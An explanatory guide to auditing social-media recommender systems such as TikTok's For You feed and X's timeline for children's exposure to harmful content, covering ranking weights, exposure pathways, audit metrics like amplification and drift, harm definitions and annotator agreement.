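# Auditing recommender systems for harmful content, risks to children and the effects of engagement optimisation

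## How a feed chooses content, and what an audit can test

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees on an online service. Recommender systems fill TikTok's For You feed, the YouTube homepage and Instagram's Explore page separately for each user. A service with millions of videos has to sort them somehow, and most large services sort mainly by the predicted chance that the user will watch, like, share or otherwise react. This is usually called engagement-based ranking, and many audits stem from the concern that a video can hold a thirteen-year-old's attention without being good for them. Feeds now contain more recommended material and less from friends or followed accounts, according to *Recommender Systems* (2026), a position paper from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

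An audit is a planned test of a recommender system. The auditor states a question, collects evidence about what the system shows or how it works, and keeps records that others can check. Auditors range from the platform's own staff to complete outsiders, and they can see very different parts of the system.

### From the full library to a short list

In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together the common design of these systems from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The first step is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules or flag them for lower placement later. This step usually runs once for all users, while the later steps differ from user to user.

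Next the system gathers candidates, which are items the user might want. The library can hold billions of items, so this step has to be fast and rather crude. Thorburn and colleagues say it typically yields about 500 items. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the company's published source code and found that X gathers about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from about 35 other sources that search for strangers' posts resembling the user's past interests, so a child who follows nobody can still receive a full feed.

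Platforms can set special rules for children at this point. TikTok says in its introduction to its recommendation system that it withholds overtly mature content from the accounts of users aged 13 to 17 and keeps videos by under-16s out of everyone's For You feed. If a harmful video gets past these rules, the system treats it like any other candidate.

### The score

For each candidate, a machine-learning model then predicts how likely this user is to react in each of several ways. TikTok's list includes liking, sharing, commenting, finishing the video, skipping it and spending a certain amount of time on it. X (2026), in the notes to its current For You code, lists fifteen predictions, among them "dwell" (lingering on a post), blocking the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

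score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

Here P₁ is the predicted probability of the first kind of reaction, and w₁ is the weight the platform gives that reaction. The probabilities are forecasts, which can be accurate or inaccurate. The weights express how much the platform values each reaction, and people at the platform either set them directly or choose the goal that software tunes them to meet. A reaction that signals displeasure, such as a tap on "not interested", normally has a negative weight.

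Suppose the system is scoring three videos for a fourteen-year-old. A like has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of 2. Only the weight on watching to the end differs between the last two columns. All the numbers are invented.

| Video | P(like) | P(share) | P(watch to end) | Score with watch weight 0.5 | Score with watch weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's dance clip | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.10 |
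| Football highlights | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.30 |
| Extreme-diet video | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 1.69 |

The low weight puts the friend's clip first and the diet video last, and the high weight reverses the order. The diet video takes first place once the watch weight passes 0.82, even though the viewer, the videos and the predictions haven't changed. The platform could also push it back down by giving "not interested" taps a negative weight. If that weight were −8 and the model predicted a 10% chance of such a tap for the diet video only, its score would fall from 1.69 to 0.89 and it would be last again.

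Real weights can be just as lopsided. In the code that Twitter, now X, released in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, according to an analysis cited by Bekavac and Mayer. Weights also change often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out, so a published table soon goes out of date. TikTok's formula seems to have had the same form. *What Makes TikTok Tick* describes an internal document in which predicted likes, comments and watching each appear next to a value for that activity.

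The choice of weights matters because user reactions can move in opposite directions. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users. The researchers, who work at the company, report repeatedly seeing model changes that improved every measure in offline tests but, once live, raised watch time while likes and other interactions fell. Treating "engagement" as one quantity would hide this difference.

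### Filtering and reordering

X and TikTok adjust their feeds after the initial scoring. In the code that Bekavac and Mayer read, X by default multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow its author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply, so a reply from an author the viewer does not follow keeps about 56% of its original score. X can set other values in production. It also lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly and, after ranking, removes posts that it has classed as spam, violence or gore. TikTok swaps out top-ranked videos that are too alike, such as those that use the same sound.

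Platforms mostly use variety rules of this sort to keep users engaged, though the rules can look like safety measures. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) explains that sameness wears users out and undermines engagement over the longer term. A rule that spaces out posts by the same author would not stop a feed from showing five different authors who all post about starving themselves.

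The step-by-step design is starting to change. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes how Kuaishou's engineers replaced the separate stages with one model that generates the list of videos directly, steered by a second model that scores the results. The system handled about a quarter of the app's requests at the time, and *Gryphon-v2* (2026) lists several more deployed systems of the same family. Another Kuaishou team, He and colleagues, kept the separate ranking stage but replaced the hand-set formula with a learned one. An auditor of such a system may find no candidate list to inspect and no table of weights to request. The aim is still clear, because both Kuaishou teams report their success first as an increase in the time people spend in the app.

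### Why a pause counts as interest

In the last step, the system learns from how users respond. It uses explicit signals that users give on purpose, such as likes and follows, and implicit signals that they may give without meaning to, such as watching, rewatching and scrolling past. A model that has learned from millions of users that people who stop on a video tend to stop on similar ones will treat a stop as evidence of interest, but it cannot directly detect why someone stopped. A girl who stops on a diet video because it upsets her produces much the same record as one who stops because she likes it.

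The test accounts in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) leave unwanted videos after one or two seconds, since a longer stay would count as a signal. It is less certain how much weight TikTok gives to watching compared with likes and follows. An earlier audit found that following an account changed the feed most. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated that work in early 2025 and found that watching had the strongest effect, which grew the longer an account watched. But records the researchers later obtained from TikTok suggested that some of their accounts' likes and follows had never registered, which would make watching look more influential by comparison. There is better evidence that watching alone can steer a feed, because both audits found this.

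Ranking by predicted engagement creates a feedback loop. A high score for a topic brings more of that topic, and each extra item is another chance to raise the score. *STRIPED Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms* (Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle in four steps: the platform collects behaviour, predicts engagement, shows the items with the highest predicted engagement and feeds the response back in. The primer is written for judges and was funded by an endowment of the American Association for Justice, the US trial lawyers' association, whose members' cases those judges will hear. Its account of the mechanism agrees with what the platforms publish.

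Suppose a boy pauses on one in four videos about fights, whatever else is in his feed. If the system shows him four, he pauses on one and skips three. If it responds by showing him twelve, he pauses on three and skips nine. His interest has not changed, but the system now has three times as many signs of it. Whether it then shows him more fight videos or fewer depends on how heavily it counts the skips. When this feedback loop continues and the feed shows more and more of one kind of content, sometimes in more extreme form, people call it a rabbit hole.

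Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, observed this loop in TikTok's mobile app, on the harmless topic of cooking as well as on fitness and sports betting. They first trained accounts to show interest in a topic, then made copies with the same viewing history so that they could vary one behaviour at a time. Copies that skipped the topic or marked it "Not Interested" were shown less of it, so users have some control over the loop. But when accounts that had skipped or rejected a topic began watching it again, it came to dominate many of their feeds once more, more often for cooking and fitness than for betting.

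### Autoplay and infinite scroll

Ranking determines what is in the feed, while autoplay and infinite scroll affect how much of it a person gets through. Autoplay starts the next item without any action by the user. Infinite scroll keeps loading more items, so the feed has no stopping point. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1520* (2026), part of a state law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, make the same distinction. A feed can have infinite scroll whether or not it meets the separate definition of an "addictive feed". The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) likewise lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system as four features.

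An auditor can keep the two effects apart with a simple product:

harmful items seen = items seen × exposure rate

The exposure rate is the share of items shown to an account that are harmful under a stated definition. A child who watches 200 videos in an evening at an exposure rate of 3% sees six harmful ones. If autoplay and endless scrolling stretch the evening to 300 videos, the child sees nine at the same rate, so an audit that reports only rates will miss the increase. If a change in ranking instead raises the rate to 5% and the evening stays at 200 videos, the child sees ten. With both changes, the child sees fifteen. An audit that reports only counts cannot show whether an increase came from longer viewing or a higher exposure rate.

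What a child sees and how much they see are not entirely separate, because a longer session also gives the ranking system more behaviour to learn from. Removing autoplay could therefore change both. Experiments would be needed to measure how large these effects are.

### Who audits, and what they can see

*Evaluating recommender systems* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023), written for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, divides evaluators into three groups. The first party is the platform, second parties work with it, as a hired auditor does, and third parties are independent of it. When judging an audit, the kind of access the evaluator had matters at least as much as which group the evaluator belongs to.

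| Access | Who usually has it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Outside researchers, campaign groups | What a feed shows to an account that behaves in a given way | Why the feed shows it, and how many children behave like that |
| User records | Researchers whom users trust with their data | What those particular people saw | What people who did not volunteer saw |
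| Internal logs and experiments | The platform, and those it admits or who can compel it | Exposure across all users, and the effect of changing one design choice | Whatever the platform did not log or test |
| Code | The platform, and in rare cases others | Which reactions count and which filters exist | What users in fact saw |

The platform can examine its own feed far better than anyone else. It can watch its recommendations in real time and run A/B tests, in which it shows two versions of a feed to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. It also has the most to lose from a bad finding. A hired auditor may get some of the same access, on terms the client helps to set. Howard and colleagues encourage platforms to let independent experts in, and cite Oracle's work inside TikTok as an example.

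The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that makes very large platforms assess and reduce systemic risks, lets regulators require a platform to explain the design and logic of its recommender. It also lets officially vetted researchers request non-public data, and Bekavac and Mayer argue that this access may extend to code.

Everyone else works mostly from outputs. Researchers and campaign groups set up test accounts, also known as sock puppets, and record what the feed shows them, or they ask real users for their histories. Campaign groups use the same tools as academics but also have a cause to advance, so their methods need to be open to checking. The work is slow, and Howard and colleagues estimate that academic literature trails the platforms' internal research by two to five years, though they spoke directly to only two social platforms. Researchers also have trouble locating a fault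 from outputs, because different faults can produce the same feed. If a self-harm video appears in a test account's feed, moderation may have missed it, the candidate search may have reached too far, or the weight on watch time may have ranked it above everything else.

A 2025 review cited by Bekavac and Mayer found that only one of 176 studies had inspected source code directly, and that study did not concern a recommender system. Bekavac and Mayer inspected the code X released in 2025, working backwards from the finished timeline through some 615,000 lines. They found thirteen points where the running system relies on something X had left out. The ranking model was missing, and all 30 ranking weights were set to zero because X keeps the real values elsewhere. They could therefore see which reactions the system predicts, but not how much weight it gives each one. In the three-video example,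 those weights alone determine whether a video ranks first or last. They also found leftover code from 2023 that no longer runs, which an auditor could mistake for live code. Even if a release were complete, outsiders could not confirm that the published code is the code in use.

Howard and colleagues would ask whether a particular design choice makes a user more or less likely to see harmful content. They see little value in asking whether recommender systems in general cause harm, since no two are alike. A platform can run an A/B test on its own users, for example by raising the weight on watch time for some of them and comparing how much harmful content each group sees. An outsider sees only the finished feed and has to build the comparison some other way.

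## Turning a concern into a measurable question

The claim that an app harms children is too broad to test. It doesn't specify which children, what harm, which part of the app or what comparison, so two auditors could reach opposite conclusions and both be right. The auditor has to replace it with a narrower question that data could answer either way.

### Writing a risk scenario

Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, proposed a method for turning a concern into a measurable question soon after the DSA came into force. The law came without guidelines on how platforms should assess risks such as harm to mental well-being, and they worried that platforms would use weak audits to make their existing practices look legitimate. They suggest breaking each risk into scenarios, short descriptions of one way the harm could happen. A scenario has five parts: who suffers the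 harm, what characterises them, what the harm is, how the platform is involved, and what the wider effect on society might be.

Meßmer and Degeling give the example of a person in their early twenties who is going through a personal crisis and whose TikTok For You feed shows an excessive number of videos describing or showing self-harm. This might worsen the mental health crisis among young adults. Auditors could test this by collecting self-harm videos from TikTok, but counting them wouldn't show whether the feed promotes them. They could run test accounts that scroll for 60 minutes a day and pause on videos about depression, which would show how fast the feed adapts but little about anyone's health. Or they could survey 1,000 users about their experiences, though users couldn't describe what the algorithm did. Meßmer and Degeling suggest ranking such methods by how much of the scenario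 each can detect and how difficult it is to carry out, and usually using more than one.

The auditor still has to define "excessive". One way is to set a limit in advance, such as one self-harm video in a hundred. For some content the limit can be zero, because a single video that teaches a child how to injure herself is a failure even if other feeds contain similar videos. Videos about dieting or sadness appear in almost any feed, so their number is hard to interpret without a baseline feed for comparison. The five-part template does not include this comparison, so an auditor should add it.

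A testable question names the user, the harm, the part of the product and the comparison. For example, an auditor could set up two TikTok accounts, both registered as a 13-year-old girl and identical except that one watches fitness videos and the other watches football. The auditor could then ask how much larger the share of videos promoting extreme diets is in the first 500 videos of the fitness account's For You feed than in the first 500 of the football account's.

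Harm can come from more than content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025), which cover the protection of minors under the DSA, also mention harmful conduct and contacts, exploitative commercial practices and overuse. Meßmer and Degeling point out that an app could harm a person in crisis by keeping them from friends and family, whatever they watch. An exposure rate would miss this, so the auditor would have to measure time spent on the app instead.

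There are usually more scenarios than auditors can test. The DSA requires platforms to consider severity and probability, but Meßmer and Degeling advise against multiplying the two into a score, since nobody can put an objective number on damage to a person's self-esteem. They sort scenarios into high and normal priority by how many people are at risk, whether the harm is reversible and what safeguards already exist. They give high priority to the scenario of a young adult swallowing a poisonous fake remedy, even if few people ever do it. They give normal priority to adverts that make insecure but otherwise healthy users feel worse about their bodies, because other media carry the same risk. That reasoning fits a personalised feed less well, because a feed can show more diet content to a user who lingers on it, which a magazine can't do.

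### How children reach harmful content

The same video can reach a child by several exposure pathways, and each needs its own test.

The simplest thing to measure is what a platform shows a new account unprompted. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) set up TikTok accounts with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. In the first part of the study, the accounts only scrolled, waiting a second or less before each scroll. An AI model classed 24% to 28% of the videos shown to the 13-year-old accounts as harmful. The definition of harmful was broad, including sexually suggestive videos and alcohol, and the accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the model's labels match human ones.

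Recommendations can also lead a child from an innocent interest to harmful content. The eSafety Commissioner describes self-help videos as a gateway to the "manosphere", a loose network of creators who claim to address men's struggles but often spread misogyny. PetaPixel's *Instagram Recommends Sexual Videos to Users as Young as 13, Study Finds* (2024) reports Wall Street Journal tests in which Instagram largely replaced comedy and stunts with sexual videos after a few short sessions. An audit of this pathway has to begin with harmless behaviour and follow the same account over time.

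For a distressed child, the danger may be repetition. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published in November 2026, describes endless, repeated exposure to content about sadness, isolation or body image as potentially harmful. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) simulated distressed users with 30 new TikTok accounts over a week. On the first day, each account searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" or "depression help". Mental health videos soon made up about 45% of the feeds of accounts that then watched them for longer than others, compared with 11% to 13% for accounts that skipped them. Searching for help brought more supportive videos, but potentially harmful ones kept appearing. The eSafety Commissioner raises a similar concern about people who watch videos about eating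 disorder recovery and are then shown other people's relapses.

Search differs from the feed because the child asks for something. Saffari and Pierri had their accounts scroll, search for terms such as "casino" or "lose weight" in the local language, and then scroll again. Between 35% and 56% of the search results were harmful. In ten of the twelve combinations of country and age, this was 1.5 to 7.5 times the rate in the feed just before the search. They conclude that search was the dominant pathway to harm in their audit, but a higher rate doesn't establish that for real children. If 15% of feed videos and 40% of search results are harmful, a child who scrolls through 200 feed videos and looks at ten search results sees thirty harmful videos in the feed and four in search. To compare the pathways for real children, an auditor would need to know how often they run such searches.

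Autoplay is a pathway too, and Meßmer and Degeling noted in 2023 that YouTube switches it on by default. An auditor should start from several harmless videos, let autoplay run without intervening and record each video that plays, because a recording of the homepage would miss this sequence.

Finally, a platform can recommend children's accounts to adults. The Star's *Instagram suggested ‘groomers’ connect with minors, US FTC says* (2025) describes a 2019 Meta document that the US Federal Trade Commission presented in court. The document covers accounts that Meta had identified as behaving in a predatory way towards children. Minors made up 27% of the accounts that Instagram suggested these users follow, compared with 7% of those it suggested to adults in general. Over three months, Instagram recommended two million minors' accounts to these users. Recording a child's feed would not reveal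 these recommendations, because they appear on the adult's screen. The 5Rights Foundation (2025), which campaigns for children's rights online, found that Instagram also suggested adults' accounts to the foundation's teenage test accounts as soon as they signed up.

### Exposure rate and time to first exposure

Most of the measures start from the same simple record. The auditor goes through the items in the order the account saw them and writes 1 for a harmful item and 0 for any other, giving a series x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The exposure rate is the sum of the series divided by its length:

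exposure rate = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The auditor has to decide when an item counts as shown. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 AI-driven accounts on X and counted every post their software recorded on the page, however briefly it appeared. Counting only videos watched for at least three seconds would answer a different question, because it would leave out videos that users scrolled past sooner.

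The measured rate of harmful content also depends on the averaging method. Suppose one account sees 10 harmful videos in 100 and another sees 10 in 400. Pooling the videos gives 20 in 500, or 4%, while averaging the two accounts' rates gives 6.25%. Morosini and colleagues average within each account first, so that an account that scrolls more doesn't count for more. Their method is usually better when the question is about children rather than videos.

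A report should also state exactly what is in the denominator. For accounts that engaged with mental health videos, Jamie and colleagues report that 22.5% of all videos in a session were potentially harmful, compared with 42.4% of feed videos alone. Each account watched only 14 search results during the week, far too few to explain the gap, so at least one of these figures must be mislabelled.

Time to first harmful item is the position of the first 1 in the series:

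T = the smallest t for which xₜ = 1

If an account sees no harmful item in 500 videos, T, the number of videos up to and including the first harmful one, is more than 500. Leaving such accounts out of an average would make the platform look worse than it is. The usual solution is a survival curve, which gives the share of sessions still free of harmful content after each number of videos.

Jamie and colleagues' curve shows why it is worth separately measuring how soon an account meets its first harmful video. After ten videos, 28.6% of sessions by engaged accounts were still free of potentially harmful videos, compared with 15.7% for accounts that watched everything equally. The engaged accounts tended to meet their first harmful video later, even though their exposure rate was higher. If harmful videos had appeared at random, even at the lower rate of 22.5%, only about 8% of the engaged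 sessions would have had none in the first ten videos. The harmful videos must have been bunched together, either later in sessions or in particular sessions.

### Amplification

Amplification compares the ranked feed with a baseline feed, either as a ratio or as a difference:

ratio = rate in ranked feed / rate in baseline feed

difference = rate in ranked feed − rate in baseline feed

Suppose the ranked feed shows an account 60 harmful videos out of 500, and the baseline feed shows it 20 out of 500. The exposure rates are 12% and 4%, so the ratio is 3 and the difference is 8 percentage points, or 40 more harmful videos per 500.

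Rates of 0.3% and 0.1% also have a ratio of 3, but they differ by only one extra video in 500. Rates of 44% and 36% differ by 8 points, but their ratio is only 1.2. The ratio shows how strongly the ranked feed favours a kind of content relative to the baseline, while the difference shows how much more of it the user gets, which Morosini and colleagues call the "dose". An auditor worried about children's health should normally report the difference, with the ratio alongside.

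The ratio is also undefined when the baseline contains no harmful items, which happens often with rare content and short sessions. This is one reason Morosini and colleagues switched to differences for their daily data. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), an audit of X, instead adds 1 to the numerator and denominator before dividing. This avoids division by zero but makes the result depend on the unit. In the example above, counting per 1,000 videos gives 121/41, or 2.95, while counting per 100 gives 13/5, or 2.6.

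Published ratios also come in different forms. Many are based on *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár and colleagues, 2021), which used Twitter's own data to compare how many users encountered a set of tweets in a group with the ranked feed and in a control group with the chronological one. Its amplification figure is the ratio minus 1, so 0% means no amplification and a threefold ratio appears as 200%. The figure measures how many people were reached, not the share of items. If every child in both groups sees at least one self-harm video, the reach is equal, even if the children with the ranked feed see fifty each.

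What amplification means depends on the baseline. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one measures the whole effect of switching feeds rather than the effect of ranking alone, because the ranked feed also draws on strangers' posts. The Meta document compared recommendations to suspected groomers with recommendations to all adults, which gives a ratio of about 3.9 and a difference of 20 percentage points. The suspected groomers may already have been following more children, and the system may have learned from that. The figures are alarming whatever the cause, but separating the possible causes takes a different comparison.

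### Drift

Drift needs at least two periods and two accounts. The auditor takes the change in the test account's exposure rate and subtracts the change in the control account's:

drift = (late rate − early rate) for the test account − (late rate − early rate) for the control account

If the test account goes from 4% to 20% while the control goes from 4% to 7%, drift is 16 − 3, or 13 percentage points. Without the control, the auditor would attribute all 16 points to the account's behaviour, including 3 that may have come from a news event, a trend or a change TikTok made for everyone.

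*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of comparison, though on harmless topics. The researchers' accounts rewatched and liked videos about gaming, food or both, and followed their creators. The researchers compared each account's feed with its own early feed and with the feeds of accounts that had another interest. Using a statistical test, they found that the feed began to change after an average of 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. An audit that stopped at 50 videos would have missed most of this. The accounts signalled their interest about as strongly as a user can, so a child who only pauses on videos might see a slower change.

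Two of the TikTok audits seem to disagree about whether searching has a lasting effect on the feed. Saffari and Pierri found about the same rate in the feed after a search as before it, and concluded that the effect was temporary. Jamie and colleagues found that mental health videos never quite disappeared, even for accounts that avoided them, and concluded that one day of searching has a lasting effect. But all 30 of their accounts had searched, so they cannot distinguish a lasting effect from the normal amount of mental health content on TikTok. Saffari and Pierri could also have missed a slow build-up, because their accounts spread the searches over five days, and from the second day onwards the "before" feed came after earlier searches.

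### Concentration

None of the overall rates depend on the order in which videos appear. The 60 harmful videos in the worked example could be spread evenly through the 500, or they could all be in the last 100. Suppose that in the second case the first 400 videos are harmless and the last 100 repeat a pattern of three harmful videos and two others. In the baseline feed, the 20 harmful videos are spread evenly.

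| Measure | 60 spread evenly | 60 in the last 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate | 12% | 12% |
| Amplification | Ratio 3, difference 8 points | Ratio 3, difference 8 points |
| First harmful video | About the 8th | The 401st |
| Drift, first 100 to last 100 | 0 points | 60 points |
| Longest run | 1 | 3 |
| Highest share in any 100 videos | 12% | 60% |

The first feed showed harmful content at a steady rate, which suggests that moderation is missing some of it or that the platform tolerates it. The second feed showed no harmful content at first and then changed completely, which looks like a rabbit hole. Fixing one problem might not affect the other. An auditor who stopped after 400 videos would have found no harmful content in the second feed.

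Concentration is the extent to which similar items appear together. The simplest measure is the longest run, meaning the most matching items in a row. It is easy to explain, but one mislabelled video can cut a run in half. The longest run also tends to grow with the length of the recording, so the auditor should compare recordings of equal length. Rules that space out similar videos can keep runs short even in a feed full of one subject. In the table, the longest run is only 3, although most of the last 100 videos are harmful. The auditor should therefore also report the highest share of matching videos in any window of, say, 100 videos.

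A third option is to measure how likely one matching video is to follow another. In Baumann and colleagues' audit, once the feed had adapted, the next video was about food 56% of the time after a food video and 49.7% of the time after an unrelated one. For gaming, the figures were 68.4% and 67%. Videos on these topics were common in the feeds but hardly clustered together.

Concentration also affects what the auditor should label. The eSafety Commissioner describes cumulative harm, in which items that might be harmless individually do damage through repetition. Most definitions would not count one video about loneliness as harmful, so a feed of 200 of them would have an exposure rate of zero. To test for cumulative harm, the auditor has to label every video on the subject and set a limit on how many can appear in a row or within a given window.

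### Choosing the measure before collecting data

| If the question is … | Use | It will not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| How much of this feed is harmful? | Exposure rate | The order of items, or how long the child watches |
| How soon does a new user meet harm? | Time to first harmful item | Anything after that item |
| Does the ranked feed favour harmful content? | Amplification ratio | Whether the content is rare or common |
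| How much extra harmful content does the user get? | Amplification difference | How large the increase is relative to the baseline |
| Does the feed change in response to behaviour? | Drift | Harm that was there from the start |
| Does the feed pile up one subject? | Longest run, highest share in a window | A single severe item |

The auditor should make this choice before seeing any data, because a platform and a campaign group could use the same recording to support opposite conclusions. In Saffari and Pierri's scrolling test, content that TikTok restricts to adults made up 8.6% of the feed for Swedish 13-year-old accounts and 24.5% for 40-year-old ones, which suggests that a safeguard is working. But content that TikTok bans for everyone made up 15.1% of the feed for the 13-year-old accounts, the highest rate of such content in the test.

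Chance is another reason. Saffari and Pierri's 13 categories of harm and 12 combinations of country and age make 156 possible results. If an auditor tested each one at the usual 5% level, about eight would look significant even if there were no real effects, and with only a few accounts in each group, these false effects could look large. Morosini and colleagues handled a similar problem on X by checking how many significant results chance alone would produce, and they found roughly twice that number.

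Saffari and Pierri chose their 21 search terms before the searches began and didn't change them after seeing the results. This is good practice, because auditors could otherwise raise the harmful share by swapping in terms that return more harmful content. A full plan would also set the definition of harm, the account's behaviour, the baseline, the number of accounts and videos, the early and late periods to compare for drift, and the result that would count as no problem. Auditors can still look for surprises in the data afterwards, but they should report those as leads and test them on a fresh set of accounts.

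## Defining harm and labelling what was shown

Most measures in an audit are based on a count of harmful items. That count depends on how the auditor defines harm and how accurately people or software apply the definition to thousands of videos. Labelling errors can easily be larger than the differences between ages or countries that the auditor hopes to find.

### Whose standard to use

Saffari and Pierri based their definition of harm on TikTok's Community Guidelines, which they turned into 13 categories, including disordered eating, self-harm, gambling, harassment and deceptive content. TikTok would find it hard to object to a standard drawn from its own rules. But the annotators had only the public text and could not know how TikTok's moderators apply it. A video they labelled "harmful" is one that a careful reader would think breaks the rules, but TikTok might not have removed it. A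 platform could also improve its score by relaxing its rules, so the auditor should save a dated copy and apply the same version throughout.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, started instead from China's regulations on protecting minors online. They studied Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and Kwai, which belongs to Kuaishou. The researchers refined a list of nine categories until they found no new type of harm in two further rounds of about 2,000 videos each. The list is closer to teenage life than TikTok's. It includes recruiters who offer minors easy money and videos that encourage pupils to drop out of school. It also includes wasting food and filtering bubble tea through socks, which an auditor in another country might not count as harmful. Because they looked for videos that feature or target adolescents, a gruesome clip made for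 adults seems to fall outside their definition even when it reaches a child.

A third option is to ask what suits a child's age. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (Xue, Nishimine and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,492 short videos that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had recommended to accounts posing as 8- and 16-year-olds. Human coders had judged whether each video was unsuitable for under-13s by the standards of US film ratings, and whether it was mentally distressing, for example by implying that something is wrong with the viewer. The paper describes three ways such videos can do harm. Some are explicitly violent or sexual, and others present crime or sex as entertainment or advertising. The rest are not meant to harm, such as videos about mental health that may remind a struggling teenager of their own symptoms.

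This is the broadest of the three definitions and the hardest to apply consistently. For example, one caption in the "fear-inducing" group belongs to a video of a python hatching. The researchers don't want platforms to remove all this material, since most of it is fine for adults. An auditor using such a definition should not present every match as a moderation failure.

### Banned, restricted or not recommended

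In a statement published by Singapore's media regulator, TikTok says that it removes content it does not allow, restricts some content to adults, and keeps some content out of the For You feed without removing it. If a banned video appears in a child's feed, moderation missed it. If an adults-only video appears in a 13-year-old's feed, the age restriction failed, but the same video in a 40-year-old's feed is not a failure. If TikTok allows a video but has said it won't recommend it, showing it in anyone's For You feed is a fault. An audit of a recommender system should record this last group separately, because a general audit of moderation would probably ignore it.

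Saffari and Pierri divided their categories into two tiers. They treated sexually suggestive content, nudity, alcohol and drugs, gambling, and graphic content as adults-only, and the other eight categories as banned for everyone. However, the right tier often depends on the video. For example, TikTok bans the promotion of disordered eating but only restricts ordinary weight-loss content. When the researchers moved this whole category to the other tier, no result changed by more than two percentage points.

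Nudity is a bigger problem because Saffari and Pierri put it in the adults-only tier, although they note in their category definitions that TikTok prohibits nudity involving minors. On Douyin and Kwai, sexualised videos of minors made up 53% of what Zhou and colleagues classed as harmful, so an auditor can't dismiss such videos as a rare exception. Assigning the tier video by video would be safer.

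The tier is also a poor guide to severity. TikTok's banned content includes both fake engagement and instructions for suicide. Zhou and colleagues drew useful boundaries between a bizarre but safe prank and a stunt that could kill someone, and between deliberate self-injury and injury as a by-product of risk-taking. An auditor could use three levels: upsetting, likely to contribute to serious harm, and directly encouraging or enabling irreversible harm. The report should give a separate rate for each level, because in an average a fall in videos about vaping could hide a rise in videos about suicide methods.

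To capture harm that comes only from repetition, the label also has to record the subject of harmless videos. A gentle video about therapy would get the subject "mental health" and a severity of zero. A workable label has five parts:

| Part of the label | Possible values | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Dieting, self-harm, gambling and so on | Measuring repetition and runs |
| Stance | Promotes, shows, warns against, supports recovery | Separating help from harm |
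| Tier | Banned, adults-only, not for recommendation, allowed | Showing which rule failed |
| Severity | None, or one of three levels | Keeping mild and grave harm apart |
| Confidence | Low, medium, high | Finding cases that need a second look |

Annotators should record their confidence separately from severity, because they may be sure that a video is only mildly harmful or suspect, without being sure, that it is gravely harmful. Saffari and Pierri asked their annotators for a confidence rating and did not offer them a "borderline" option, which would have mixed confidence with severity.

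### How well people agree

Even when software does most of the labelling, the auditor needs people to judge a sample of items to provide reference labels. Saffari and Pierri drew 300 videos at random, 25 for each combination of country and age. Two native speakers per country labelled the videos independently, then settled their disagreements together.

Native speakers matter because harmful videos often rely on slang and irony. Zhou and colleagues found self-harm videos that called the practice "dimple art", and about 11% of the harmful videos they examined used similar disguises. But many videos in a feed may not be in the country's own language. When Saffari and Pierri's accounts only scrolled, just 10% to 21% of the videos were in the national language. In France, 46% were in English and 27% in other languages. An auditor should check the mix of languages before hiring annotators.

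Two people can agree often by luck, especially when most videos are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Chance agreement is what they would reach if each kept the same overall share of "harmful" labels but assigned them at random. Saffari and Pierri's annotators agreed on 80.3% of videos and had a kappa of 0.54, which implies chance agreement of about 57%. By a common convention, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate. Kappa was 0.65 for the Italian pair, 0.48 for the Swedish pair and 0.42 for the French pair, so annotators who had read the same rules often disagreed about which videos broke them.

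Readers can also use the formula to check published figures. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot, three Italian speakers labelled 100 videos. The researchers report 87.3% agreement and a Fleiss' kappa (the version for more than two annotators) of 0.45. These two figures are consistent only if about 13% of the labels were "harmful", but the final labels marked 41 of the 100 videos as harmful. With that share, 87.3% agreement would give a kappa above 0.7, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

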